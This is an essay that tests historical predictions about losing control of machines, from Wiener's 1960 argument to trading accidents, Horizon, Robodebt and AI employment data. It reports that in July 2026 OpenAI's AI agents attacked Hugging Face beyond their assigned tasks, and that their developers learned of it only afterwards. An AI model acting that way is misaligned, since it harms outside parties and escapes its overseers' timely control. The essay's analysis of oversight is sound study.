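Sinick concluded that Wiener's predictions look naive in hindsight. Unemployment was around 6 percent when Wiener wrote and around 7 percent in later decades, a small difference that the movement of work abroad might explain. Sinick thought Wiener had relied on a single argument that felt strong (employers will fire people whose work a machine can do) and had paid too little attention to economics and the history of earlier inventions.

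Several readers disagreed in the comments. One said that events had not refuted Wiener, because he was writing about a revolution that would devalue the human brain, and so far machines had mostly devalued human limbs. Another could not find where Wiener gave a specific time scale, and argued that if machines could match a person of average intelligence and cost less than the minimum wage, they would clearly cause a great deal of unemployment, and the adjustments economists rely on would not help.

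The letter to Reuther makes the defence much weaker because it gives a time scale. Wiener's claim about what would follow if such machines arrived may be sound, but he also said that they would arrive by about 1969, and they did not.

Wiener's conditional claim is clearest in *Cybernetics*, where he writes that once the second industrial revolution is complete, the average person or anyone below "has nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". Whether that revolution has ever been complete depends on what he meant by it. The commenter took him to mean machines that could do any job an average person can. Sinick replied that Wiener expected skilled scientists and administrators to still have work, whereas machines with general intelligence would probably threaten their jobs too. Sinick thought that only Wiener's later writings, such as the 1960 paper on machines too fast for people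 to correct, were about machines of that kind.

Sinick's reading fits the text better. Wiener wrote of the brain's "simpler and more routine decisions", and by 2013 machines had taken over many of those, including finding a route and adding up groceries. Yet average people still sold their labor, so on this reading Wiener seems to have been wrong about what they had to offer. Most jobs also require sight, touch, conversation and some ability to cope when things go wrong. On the commenter's reading, the condition had not been met and the claim was "not yet testable".

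Some of the readers objected to using the unemployment rate, since it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. One pointed out that the share of American men in the labor force had fallen from 87.5 percent in 1950 to about 70 percent. Sinick answered that more men were now students or retired, that more wives had jobs, and that the country was still recovering from a recession. These reasons probably explain much of the decline, though any men who gave up looking for work after their plants closed would also be part of it. Another reader worried more about union workers who lose factory jobs and end up at Wal-Mart. That is a real loss, and it fits the record better than the mass unemployment Wiener predicted.

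### The condition in 2026

AI systems now write software, draft documents and answer customers' questions, so Wiener's condition is much closer to being met than when Sinick and his readers argued about it. If it is starting to hold, the first signs should appear among people who mostly do these tasks at work.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no evidence of widespread job displacement in payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people, not dismissed more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI mainly does tasks in place of workers.

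The 19 percent is the gap between two groups of jobs, not the share of jobs that disappeared. The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* (2026) reports that young workers' employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed jobs and rose by 10 percent in the others. If both groups started at 100, they would now be at 89 and 110, a gap of 19 percent. About half of that gap comes from growth in the other jobs. A year earlier, the gap was 13 percent.

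Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap persists when they leave out technology firms and allow for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they allow for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in their payroll sample.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey and found no such warning sign. They studied people aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree and who were no longer enrolled in school. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared June to August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years. The rate did not spike, nor did it rise significantly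 relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two points to the rate, but there was still no statistically significant increase in 2026.

Both studies could be right, because Brynjolfsson and his colleagues counted jobs in particular occupations, while Fairlie and Wu counted people without work. If a graduate can't find a programming job and works in a hospital's billing office instead, employment in programming falls but unemployment doesn't rise. Wiener's prediction would come true only if workers could no longer move into other kinds of work like this. So far most young graduates still seem able to, though these figures don't show how many had to accept lower pay or work they didn't want.

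## Wiener, 1960: machines too fast for people to correct

On 27 December 1959, at a scientific meeting in Chicago, Wiener lectured on machines that do what their owners told them and cause a disaster before anyone can step in. His employment forecast, by contrast, concerned machines that work as their owners intend. The journal *Science* printed a version of the lecture on 6 May 1960.

### The argument

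Wiener rejected the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in, and the conclusion that people could therefore always step in and change what it was doing. He allowed that people might "sooner or later" understand every part of any machine they make. But a computer that is faster than its makers, even if it is no more intelligent, may finish its task long before they work out how it is doing it. By then their criticism is useless, just as a driver may see a wall and brake too late to avoid hitting it.

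Wiener then used the idea of feedback to argue that the power to stop a machine is not enough, because people also have to know in time that it needs stopping. He compared people without that knowledge to patients with locomotor ataxia, a nervous disorder, who have sound muscles but cannot stand because they cannot feel the position of their limbs. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner could switch it off on any day, but he may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

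Wiener gave no formula, but his condition for control amounts to this:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is beyond repair

Fast machines shrink the right-hand side. Learning machines, he argued, also increase the left, because their designers need longer to understand them. The game-playing programs of 1960 rated a position by adding up factors, such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, each multiplied by a weight:

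score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

In the simplest programs, the programmer fixed the weight given to each factor. A learning program stopped from time to time to review earlier games and changed its weights to those that best matched the games won. After 10 to 20 hours of training, checkers programs of this kind could beat the people who wrote them. The programmers had chosen the factors, but Wiener thought they no longer effectively understood how the machine reached many of its conclusions.

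Finally, Wiener expected machines to carry out their goals literally, like the charm that grants wishes in W. W. Jacobs' story "The Monkey's Paw". A man in the story wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire.

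Wiener thought it "quite in the cards" that learning machines would one day program the pushing of the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game left out something the country cared about, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

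None of these claims has a date. The article's only dated forecast came from some of Wiener's friends, who expected machines to play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, that is, between 1970 and 1985. Wiener said he was no chess expert and made no forecast of his own. In 1983 Belle, a chess computer from Bell Laboratories, became the first machine to earn a master rating in the United States, so the forecast came true two years before its deadline.

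### Samuel's reply

Wiener's best evidence was the checkers program at IBM. Arthur Samuel, who wrote the program, disagreed with him in a reply published in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the passage that Today in Science History reprints, Samuel says that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and puts out nothing that people have not put in, except when it malfunctions. Any intentions it seems to have, he says, are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer set. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Samuel called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he still wrote of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

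Samuel had a good point about where a machine's goals come from, but Wiener's argument doesn't require a machine with a will. The bottle factory has no purpose except the one its owner gave it, yet it ruins him. The two men really disagreed about whether people who write the rules can also foresee the results. Samuel's own program was an awkward example for his side, since it could beat him even though he had written every rule in it.

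To refute Wiener, Samuel needed to show that people who know a machine's instructions will also foresee trouble in time to prevent it. Accidents in which a machine followed its instructions exactly are therefore a fair test of that claim, and the American stock market has had two large ones.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The first came fifty years to the day after Wiener's article. Staff at two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints most of the summary.

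Share prices had been falling all day because of worries about European debt, and buyers were becoming scarce. A mutual fund company then started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set the program to keep its sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program sold the contracts in about 20 minutes, while the same company had needed more than five hours to sell as many in an earlier sale that used people as well as several programs.

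| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, resell contracts they have just bought; the price falls about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The same traders pass 27,000 contracts back and forth, and the price falls another 1.7 percent |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange halts trading in the contract for five seconds |
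| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at sensible prices |
| 3:08 | The futures price is nearly back to where it was before the drop |

The program's only feedback was trading volume, which was the wrong thing to measure. When the high-frequency traders resold their contracts, volume rose, so the program sold faster even though buyers were disappearing. By 2:45:28, buy orders had fallen to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. The fund company had instructed the program to sell regardless of price, though presumably nobody there wanted that.

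The people who might have stepped in could not keep up. Many trading firms' systems shut themselves off, as designed, and staff had to work out whether the prices on their screens were real. Some firms switched to trading by hand but could handle only a few securities, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. With so few buyers left, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent higher or lower than a few minutes before, including some at a penny a share and others at $100,000.

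The exchanges cancelled all those trades after the market closed. Trades at less extreme prices stood, so anyone who had sold at half price took the loss. The main indexes ended the day down about 3 percent.

The price fell for 13 minutes, and regulators took nearly five months to explain why. They released preliminary findings on 18 May and the full report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Even then, it was still debatable who was to blame. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010, revised 2014) found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last remaining buy orders ahead of slower traders. They also thought that such crashes probably have little effect on markets' ability to direct money where it is needed.

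### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American shares. In late July 2012 it set out to install new software on eight servers that sent orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped the program once an order was complete, and nobody had tested the program since. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what followed.

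At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began to e-mail staff about an error involving the old program. It sent 97 e-mails before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. When trading began, the eighth server kept filling customers' orders after they were complete. Senior staff noticed almost immediately that an account was accumulating shares, but they could not tell why. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working properly, which started the old program on those as well.

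Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then the servers had turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares it never meant to buy and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the malfunction. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, and the SEC later fined it $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

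Knight's case matches Wiener's bottle factory, but with shares instead of bottles and 45 minutes instead of six months. Knight could have disconnected its servers at any time, but its staff didn't know when to turn the machine off, as Wiener had said people wouldn't. The SEC found that they had needed clear guidance on this.

Samuel could fairly say that Knight's servers produced nothing that its programmers had not put in, but that didn't help Knight. The mistake was an ordinary one that the SEC thought a simple double-check could have caught, but the servers acted so fast that it nearly bankrupted the firm.

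Wiener's speed claim counts as fulfilled if a machine does serious harm while the people able to stop it are still working out what is going on. Both accidents fit, so the grade is "happened". The claim had no deadline, which made it easier to fulfil, but Wiener deserves more credit for it than Butler does for predicting greater dependence. Computers were getting faster in 1960, and anyone could have predicted that they would keep getting faster. Far fewer people expected to lose control as a result, and the programmer who wrote the leading learning program denied in print that this would happen.

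### Brakes that need no understanding

Wiener proposed that human understanding should develop as fast as the machines did. Regulators chose a simpler remedy. They halt trading when prices move too far and look for the reason afterwards.

After the flash crash, the exchanges introduced pauses for individual shares. In April 2013 they began to replace these with price bands, which prevent trades too far from a share's recent price. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* puts their width at 5 percent for the larger companies and 10 percent for most others, doubled near the start and end of the day. If the price stays at the edge of its band, trading in the share stops for five minutes. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made the bands permanent, after the exchanges reported having to cancel fewer trades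 than before. The bands have also caused problems. On 24 August 2015 they narrowed on schedule at 9:45 a.m., while prices were still recovering from a sharp fall, and trading firms complained that this held back the recovery. The exchanges later changed how they reopen trading to avoid repeated pauses.

Circuit breakers for the whole market date from 1988, and the exchanges revised them in 2012. A fall of 7 or 13 percent in the S&P 500 now stops all share trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes late in the day, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading until the next day. The breakers tripped four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. On 16 March the index was down 7 percent one second after the opening. An industry working group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market without doing harm, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change*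 (2021). The group was not neutral, since its members included the exchanges that run the system, but the timing records support its finding that the halts worked as intended. Staff halted trading in the futures market by hand, which took about a minute, and some 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime.

Limits on individual brokers have a weaker record. In November 2010, the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls against mistaken orders. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that accumulated shares in 2012, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* describes the case as the first in which the SEC enforced the rule.

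A circuit breaker gives people more time to understand a machine before the harm is irreversible, though it doesn't help them understand it any faster. This works because closing a stock market for fifteen minutes does little damage. An aircraft or missile in flight can't be safely paused in this way.

### The button

Warning systems have falsely reported nuclear attacks several times, and people caught the mistake each time. The alarms of 1979 and 1983 are among the best known. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defense headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile launch because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and decided within minutes that the alarm was false, but fighter aircraft had already taken off.

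On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He didn't trust the system, and he thought a real attack would begin with far more than five missiles. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

A missile takes about half an hour to travel between the two countries, which left just enough time to think. The American officers also had a second source of information. Petrov had none at first, because ground radar could not yet have detected missiles so far away. He had to rely on his judgment, so his case is weaker evidence that people can be counted on to catch such errors. The record is also biased, because if someone had failed to catch one of these alarms, the resulting nuclear war might have left no one to assess Wiener's prediction.

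These were failures of warning systems that did not learn, and people still made the decision. Wiener was writing about learning machines that program the launch itself, and as far as is publicly known, no country has handed that decision to one. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of every step critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Russia joined neither statement. These are political promises without inspections, and they leave some room for machines. A president who has ten minutes to approve or reject a computer's assessment has some control over the decision, but perhaps not much.

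Wiener gave no deadline and said only that such a use was quite likely, so the war claim is "not yet testable".

### A learning machine in July 2026

Wiener claimed that designers would not understand how a learning machine reaches its conclusions, and that they might therefore fail to see harm coming in time. The first part is truer of present AI than it was of Samuel's checkers program. Samuel chose the factors his program considered and let it adjust their weights. In a large language model, training produces both the factors and their weights as billions of numbers, and researchers can so far explain only part of what those numbers do.

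The second part was seriously tested in July 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) dates the attack to 9 to 13 July, though some accounts date its start to the 11th. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the attackers were its own models, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, dates the company's own discovery to 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

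The designers therefore learned what their machines had done only after the harm, as Wiener said they might, so the claim about learning is rated "happened". Samuel's reply is weaker here than in the Wall Street cases, where the fund's selling program and Knight's servers followed rules that programmers had written. OpenAI described its models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and no programmer had written a rule that led from those tasks to an attack on another company. Samuel could still say that people built the models and chose how to train them. That makes people responsible for the result, but it doesn't help them predict it.

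### Minutes, days or for good

In the market accidents and the July attack, the loss of control was temporary. A safeguard ended the fall in the futures price after 13 minutes, Knight's staff stopped their servers after 45, and the attack on Hugging Face was over within days. People could also repair or pay for much of the damage. Exchanges cancelled trades, and Knight's losses nearly destroyed the firm but did not bring down the market.

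Even a brief loss of control could do permanent harm. If the machine controlled nuclear weapons, a few minutes would be enough, even if it switched off when told to afterwards. People could also lose the ability ever to overrule a machine again, which is what this history means by machine control. Wiener feared that too. He wrote that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together, and that Butler's catastrophe comes nearer as machines improve, though he also expected the brain to remain superior at some level for a long time. He set no date for the catastrophe and it has not happened, so his prediction remains "not yet testable", like Butler's.

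Temporary losses are poor evidence that people will meet a machine they can never overrule, because nothing in the market cases kept anyone from pulling the plug once they knew they should. They say more about the danger of a short lapse with permanent results. Suppose that each lapse has a probability *p* of doing harm that nobody can undo, and that the lapses are independent. The chance of at least one such disaster in *n* lapses is

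1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1 percent, fifty lapses carry a risk of about 39 percent. The 1 percent is invented for the example, and the true figure depends mostly on what people connect their fast machines to. A trading program that can lose a great deal of money in 45 minutes still cannot launch a missile unless someone has connected it to a launch system.

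## Ellul and Weizenbaum, 1954 to 1976: systems no one understands or can remove

Jacques Ellul and Joseph Weizenbaum feared systems that people could study for years and still neither explain nor give up, whereas Wiener feared machines that would do harm before anyone had time to understand them. Ellul wrote about whole societies and thought that organizing an office had much in common with building an aircraft, while Weizenbaum, a programmer, wrote about computer programs.

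### Ellul: technique that no one can refuse

Ellul (1954) argued in *The Technological Society* that people stop choosing between methods once they can measure the results. The most efficient method prevails regardless of anyone's preference, just as four is greater than three. His "technique" included propaganda and office routine, and machines were only a small part of it. The French title, which *Ellul and Technique* translates as "Technique, the Stake of the Century", makes this clearer than the English one.

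He also thought that each technique creates problems that only another technique can solve. For instance, garbage-disposal units in kitchen sinks save housework but pollute the rivers, so engineers have to find a way to clean the water. He concluded that a civilization's technical progress halts or reverses only when the whole society collapses.

This law is very hard to score. Ellul applied it to technique as a whole and expressly not to any particular technique, so the disappearance of telegrams does not count against him. Only an intact society that gave up technical progress altogether would refute him. No society has done so yet, and he set no deadline, so the grade is "not yet testable". In a foreword to the 1964 American edition, he added that the forecast would hold unless a general war destroyed technological society, God intervened, or enough people saw the danger and resolved to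 change course.

Ellul also writes that a community can no longer refuse a highway, a high-tension line or a dam, a claim that is easier to test. In 1959, five years after the French edition, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors rejected most of the freeways planned for the city. In 1983 campaigners stopped a dam that would have flooded part of the Franklin River valley in Tasmania, Australia. Many other communities have fought such projects and lost, but Ellul said that refusal was no longer possible, so the grade is "did not happen".

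### Weizenbaum: patchworks and commitments

Weizenbaum became famous in the 1960s for ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's sentences into questions. People confided in it, which dismayed him and helped lead him to write *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Two of the book's claims concern dependence.

The first is that large programs, built up by many people, become incomprehensible to everyone and yet are still used to make decisions. Weizenbaum (1972) had already argued this in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, an article for *Science*. His example of a program whose answers people can challenge is Mathlab, which does applied mathematics. If a user thinks an answer is wrong and there is no bug, the user disagrees with a mathematical theory and can look it up. Many government and military programs, including those that selected targets in Vietnam,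 were not based on any such theory. He called them "enormous patchworks" of techniques that programmers had strung together to make them work. Most of the original programmers had usually left by the time such a system came into use. In an essay on programmers who work this way, Weizenbaum (1975) adds that changing such a program makes other parts of it collapse, because nobody planned how the parts would interact.

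Weizenbaum concluded that no human was responsible any longer for "what the machine says" and that people had no basis for challenging it. *The Limits of Computation*, an article about ELIZA and its successors, quotes this passage and also a qualification. Weizenbaum thought that even huge systems could remain comprehensible if they were models of very robust theories, so his complaint was about how people built large programs rather than about size alone.

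The second claim is that institutions cannot remove a computer once they have built it into their work. In a passage that Rough Type's *Eliza's world* quotes, Weizenbaum writes that a computer can become so enmeshed in a structure that removing it would fatally impair the whole. He admits that this is "virtually a tautology", and it is, since a computer too enmeshed to remove cannot be removed. But events can still show how often institutions become that dependent.

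Weizenbaum's own example was banking. *The Limits of Computation* reports that the number of checks Americans wrote each year doubled from four billion in 1943 to eight billion in 1952, and that bankers expected 14 billion by 1960. At General Electric, Weizenbaum helped design the system that processed checks automatically for the Bank of America. In an interview with ben-Aaron (1985), *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*, he said that without computers the banks might have had to decentralize, and that he never thought about the social effects at the time because the work was too much fun. This is drift in the sense used here, because each bank bought a machine to deal with its checks without deciding to become permanently dependent on computers.

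Weizenbaum disagreed with Ellul about the cause. He told ben-Aaron that the idea that science and technology are autonomous was "profoundly false", and he thought people used it as an excuse for doing work they should have refused. This disagreement matters less for scoring the predictions than whether the systems turned out as he described.

### Horizon: shortfalls that did not exist

Evidence for Weizenbaum's first claim would be an institution acting on results that neither its staff nor the system's makers could explain. If someone could explain the errors all along, the failure had another cause. People often cite two scandals in his support, one British and one Australian, and official inquiries have examined both thoroughly enough to show whether anyone could explain the errors.

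Britain's state-owned Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 1999 and 2000. Fujitsu, a Japanese computer company, ran it. Self-employed sub-postmasters managed most of the branches and regularly compared the cash they held with the amount Horizon had calculated. The Post Office made them pay for any shortfall.

A fault from October 2015 shows how a false shortfall could arise. A sub-postmistress who served the Scottish town of Dalmellington recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not clear, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the money four times:

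recorded £32,000 − received £8,000 = apparent shortfall £24,000

Fujitsu then discovered that the same fault had occurred more than a hundred times since 2010. A sub-postmaster could not trace such an error because Fujitsu held the records that would reveal it. *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (Rosenberg, 1980), a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, had described people in this position, who must either do the computer's work themselves or accept its output uncritically.

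Prosecutors charged many sub-postmasters with theft or false accounting. Courts convicted about 1,000 people, according to the public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, which published its first volume in July 2025. Williams thought that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result. As Weizenbaum had predicted, the accused had almost no basis for challenging the computer's figures, because English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, which the accused did not have.

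Fujitsu's support staff kept a log of known errors in Horizon. In 2010 they met Post Office staff to discuss a fault that had affected dozens of branches, and someone noted that publicity might affect court cases in which sub-postmasters disputed the system's figures.

The truth came out because the sub-postmasters found one another. *Computer Weekly* published seven of their stories in 2009, and 555 sub-postmasters eventually sued. Their expert witness studied the error log, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust". Williams found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the system could make errors, but the organization "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

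The Horizon case only partly supports Weizenbaum. Nobody at Fujitsu or the Post Office had a complete list of Horizon's faults, and some discrepancies went unexplained for years. But the convictions continued for so long mainly because the Post Office denied faults that engineers had already written down.

### Robodebt: a mistake in division

Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, was much simpler. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used it to reclaim welfare payments from people it suspected of hiding income. Their entitlements depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures usually covered a whole year. The scheme often divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

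Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and then claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting that she had no income. The calculation would be

A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000.

The program would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each of the thirteen fortnights when she earned nothing, and the government would demand back money it had rightly paid her. She would have to prove the debt wrong, perhaps with payslips several years old. Government staff had previously checked such cases before raising a debt, but the new scheme removed most of those checks.

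People could find the error without reading any code. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging of this kind did not fit the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled against it several times. The department did not appeal to a court, and it kept using the method. The government finally conceded in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the people it had pursued.

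The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report.

Robodebt bears out Weizenbaum's fear that nobody would take responsibility for a computer's results, but it is not evidence of incomprehensible programs. Officials could not plead that the program was too complicated, because they could have understood it in an afternoon, and some had received the correct explanation in writing before it began.

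### Old code in government

Weizenbaum's description fits old government software better, because most of the people who wrote it have left. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, listed the ten federal systems most in need of modernization. They were between 8 and 51 years old, and several used COBOL, a business programming language from 1959 that few young programmers learn. The tax agency's main file on individual taxpayers dates from the 1960s, and much of its code is in assembly language, which is even harder to read.

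Manuals only partly solve this problem. The Danish computer scientist Naur (1985) argued that when programmers write a program, they are mainly building up knowledge, especially of how the program matches the activity it serves. When the last of them retires, the code remains, but a newcomer has to work out from the text why it does what it does.

In April 2020 the governor of New Jersey appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, because claims from people who had lost their jobs in the pandemic were overwhelming the state's unemployment system. The historian Mar Hicks has argued that the old COBOL program kept working and that the trouble was in the website people used to file claims, which was written in a newer language. If Hicks is right, the episode doesn't show that the government had forgotten how its own computers worked, as it first seemed to.

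Programmers also found and repaired two-digit dates in enormous amounts of old code before the year 2000, which they could not have done if no one could understand the code. A few people can work out how these systems operate, but the work is slow and expensive, and their understanding is incomplete. That is a serious weakness, though less serious than what Weizenbaum predicted.

### Nobody knows how to make a pencil

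Perhaps none of this is new. Leonard Read, an American advocate of free markets, pointed out in his essay "I, Pencil" (1958) that no single person knows how to make a pencil. One person can fell a cedar and another can mine graphite, but neither could do the other's job, and people buy pencils without worrying about it.

Weizenbaum accepted part of this argument. His granddaughter Natalie quotes a passage on her blog from his 1976 book, where he says that people always understand things at a certain level. Everyone who makes change uses arithmetic, but few people know the axioms behind it. Rosenberg quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who thought people had to take it on faith that other specialists knew what they were doing.

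That faith is justified for pencils. If the leads keep snapping, the factory can call its graphite supplier or the people who fire the leads, and one of them will find the cause. The knowledge is spread across many people, but someone has each piece of it. They also need to know very little about one another's work, because nothing the logger does changes how graphite behaves.

In a patchwork program, the cause may lie in how two parts interact, and it is possible that nobody has ever studied that. A program with *n* parts has

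n(n − 1) / 2

pairs of parts that might interfere with each other. With 100 parts, that makes 4,950 pairs. A hundred specialists could each know one part perfectly and still know nothing about most of the pairs. Good designers prevent most parts from affecting one another, which is one reason why large programs can stay comprehensible.

A fair test of whether people understand a system is whether any group of them, pooling what they know, could explain a wrong result before it does serious harm. One clerk could have done this for Robodebt. A few engineers at Fujitsu could have done it for many of Horizon's faults, although there may have been nobody who could explain others. Rosenberg argued that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is asking and for what purpose. An airline's reservation system can be clear to the clerk who uses it every day but obscure to the analyst who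 has to change it.

People need research or a simpler system when nobody understands the one they have. If somebody has already logged the fault and managers deny it, they need disclosure instead, which the sub-postmasters obtained only by going to court.

### Programs that nobody wrote

Large language models fail this test far more often than Horizon did. *What computers shouldn’t do*, a University of St Andrews lecture on Weizenbaum's book, uses the chess computer Deep Blue to illustrate incomprehensibility. A person may know how Deep Blue works but not why it made a particular move against Garry Kasparov, the world champion it beat in 1997. Its engineers had written the rules by which it judged positions, so they could retrace a move with enough patience. Engineers can retrace every multiplication behind a language model's answer, but the numbers come from training and have no labels to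 show what they stand for.

Researchers are trying to supply the labels. In March 2025 a team at Anthropic published a study of how one of its Claude models adds 36 and 59. They found that one path in the network estimates the size of the answer while another works out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the 1. The team said that its tools gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried, and that even a short prompt could take hours of work.

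Weizenbaum was therefore right that people would rely on programs nobody could fully explain, but he expected a different cause. He described patchworks whose many authors gradually lose track of what they have made, whereas nobody understood the learned models to begin with. Employers already use such models to sort job applications, and banks use them to flag suspicious payments, so some of these programs do take part in decisions. But researchers can explain some of what the models do, and developers can measure how often they go wrong even without knowing why. Taking learned models and ordinary programs together, the first claim has "partly happened", and the evidence for it is stronger now than when Weizenbaum died in 2008.

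AI also writes a growing share of ordinary code. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Google said in February 2026 that AI agents wrote about half of its code and that its engineers reviewed it. Both companies sell AI coding tools, and these are their own counts, which don't measure how well anyone understands the code.

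Natalie, a programmer, thinks writing a program is essential to understanding its logic. She found the same idea in her grandfather's book, where he compares programming to ordinary writing, in which people write "because", stop, and discover that they do not know the reason. An engineer who approves generated code has read it but has not been tested in this way. But the same AI tools can explain a COBOL program to someone who never learned the language, so they might restore some understanding that institutions had lost. The effect of AI-written code is "not yet testable", and will be easier to judge once companies have spent some years repairing generated code that none of their staff wrote.

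### The price of switching off

Weizenbaum's second claim does not depend on the first, because people may understand a system thoroughly and still be unable to remove it. Kaczynski, who had read Ellul, later predicted that people would be unable to turn their machines off for much the same reason.

Few organizations have had a stronger reason to get rid of a computer system than the Post Office had with Horizon, whose data was used to send people who ran its branches to prison. The Post Office has tried more than once to replace it. But in 2025, more than five years after the High Court's ruling, it extended Fujitsu's contract again because the replacement it was building was late and over budget. Branches were still doing their accounts on a later version of Horizon.

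Satellite navigation is a larger case, and governments have paid for estimates of the cost of losing it. RTI International, a research institute, estimated in 2019 for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that losing GPS for 30 days would cost the United States about $1 billion a day. The figure could be 50% higher in the planting season, because many farmers use satellites to steer their tractors. A study by the consultancy London Economics, published by the British government in 2023, put the cost to Britain of losing satellite navigation at £1.4 billion for one day and £7.6 billion for a week.

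It is hard to see how both estimates can be right. A billion dollars was less than 2 percent of what the American economy produced in a day, while £1.4 billion was nearly a fifth of a day's output in Britain. The British are surely not ten times as dependent on the same satellites. The researchers must have counted different things, or made very different guesses about how well people would cope. In the British study the remaining six days of the week cost about £1 billion each,

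(7.6 − 1.4) / 6 ≈ 1.03,

which is less than the first day. People might adapt after the first shock, though a week also includes a weekend.

Even the higher figure does not support Weizenbaum's claim that removal would fatally impair the whole structure. A week without satellite navigation would be extremely expensive, and some people might die because ambulances arrived late, but Britain would survive. The estimates are also for a sudden failure. If a government gave ten years' notice that satellite navigation would end, phone networks and power companies could buy other sources of the precise time they now get from the satellites, and ships could go back to radio beacons.

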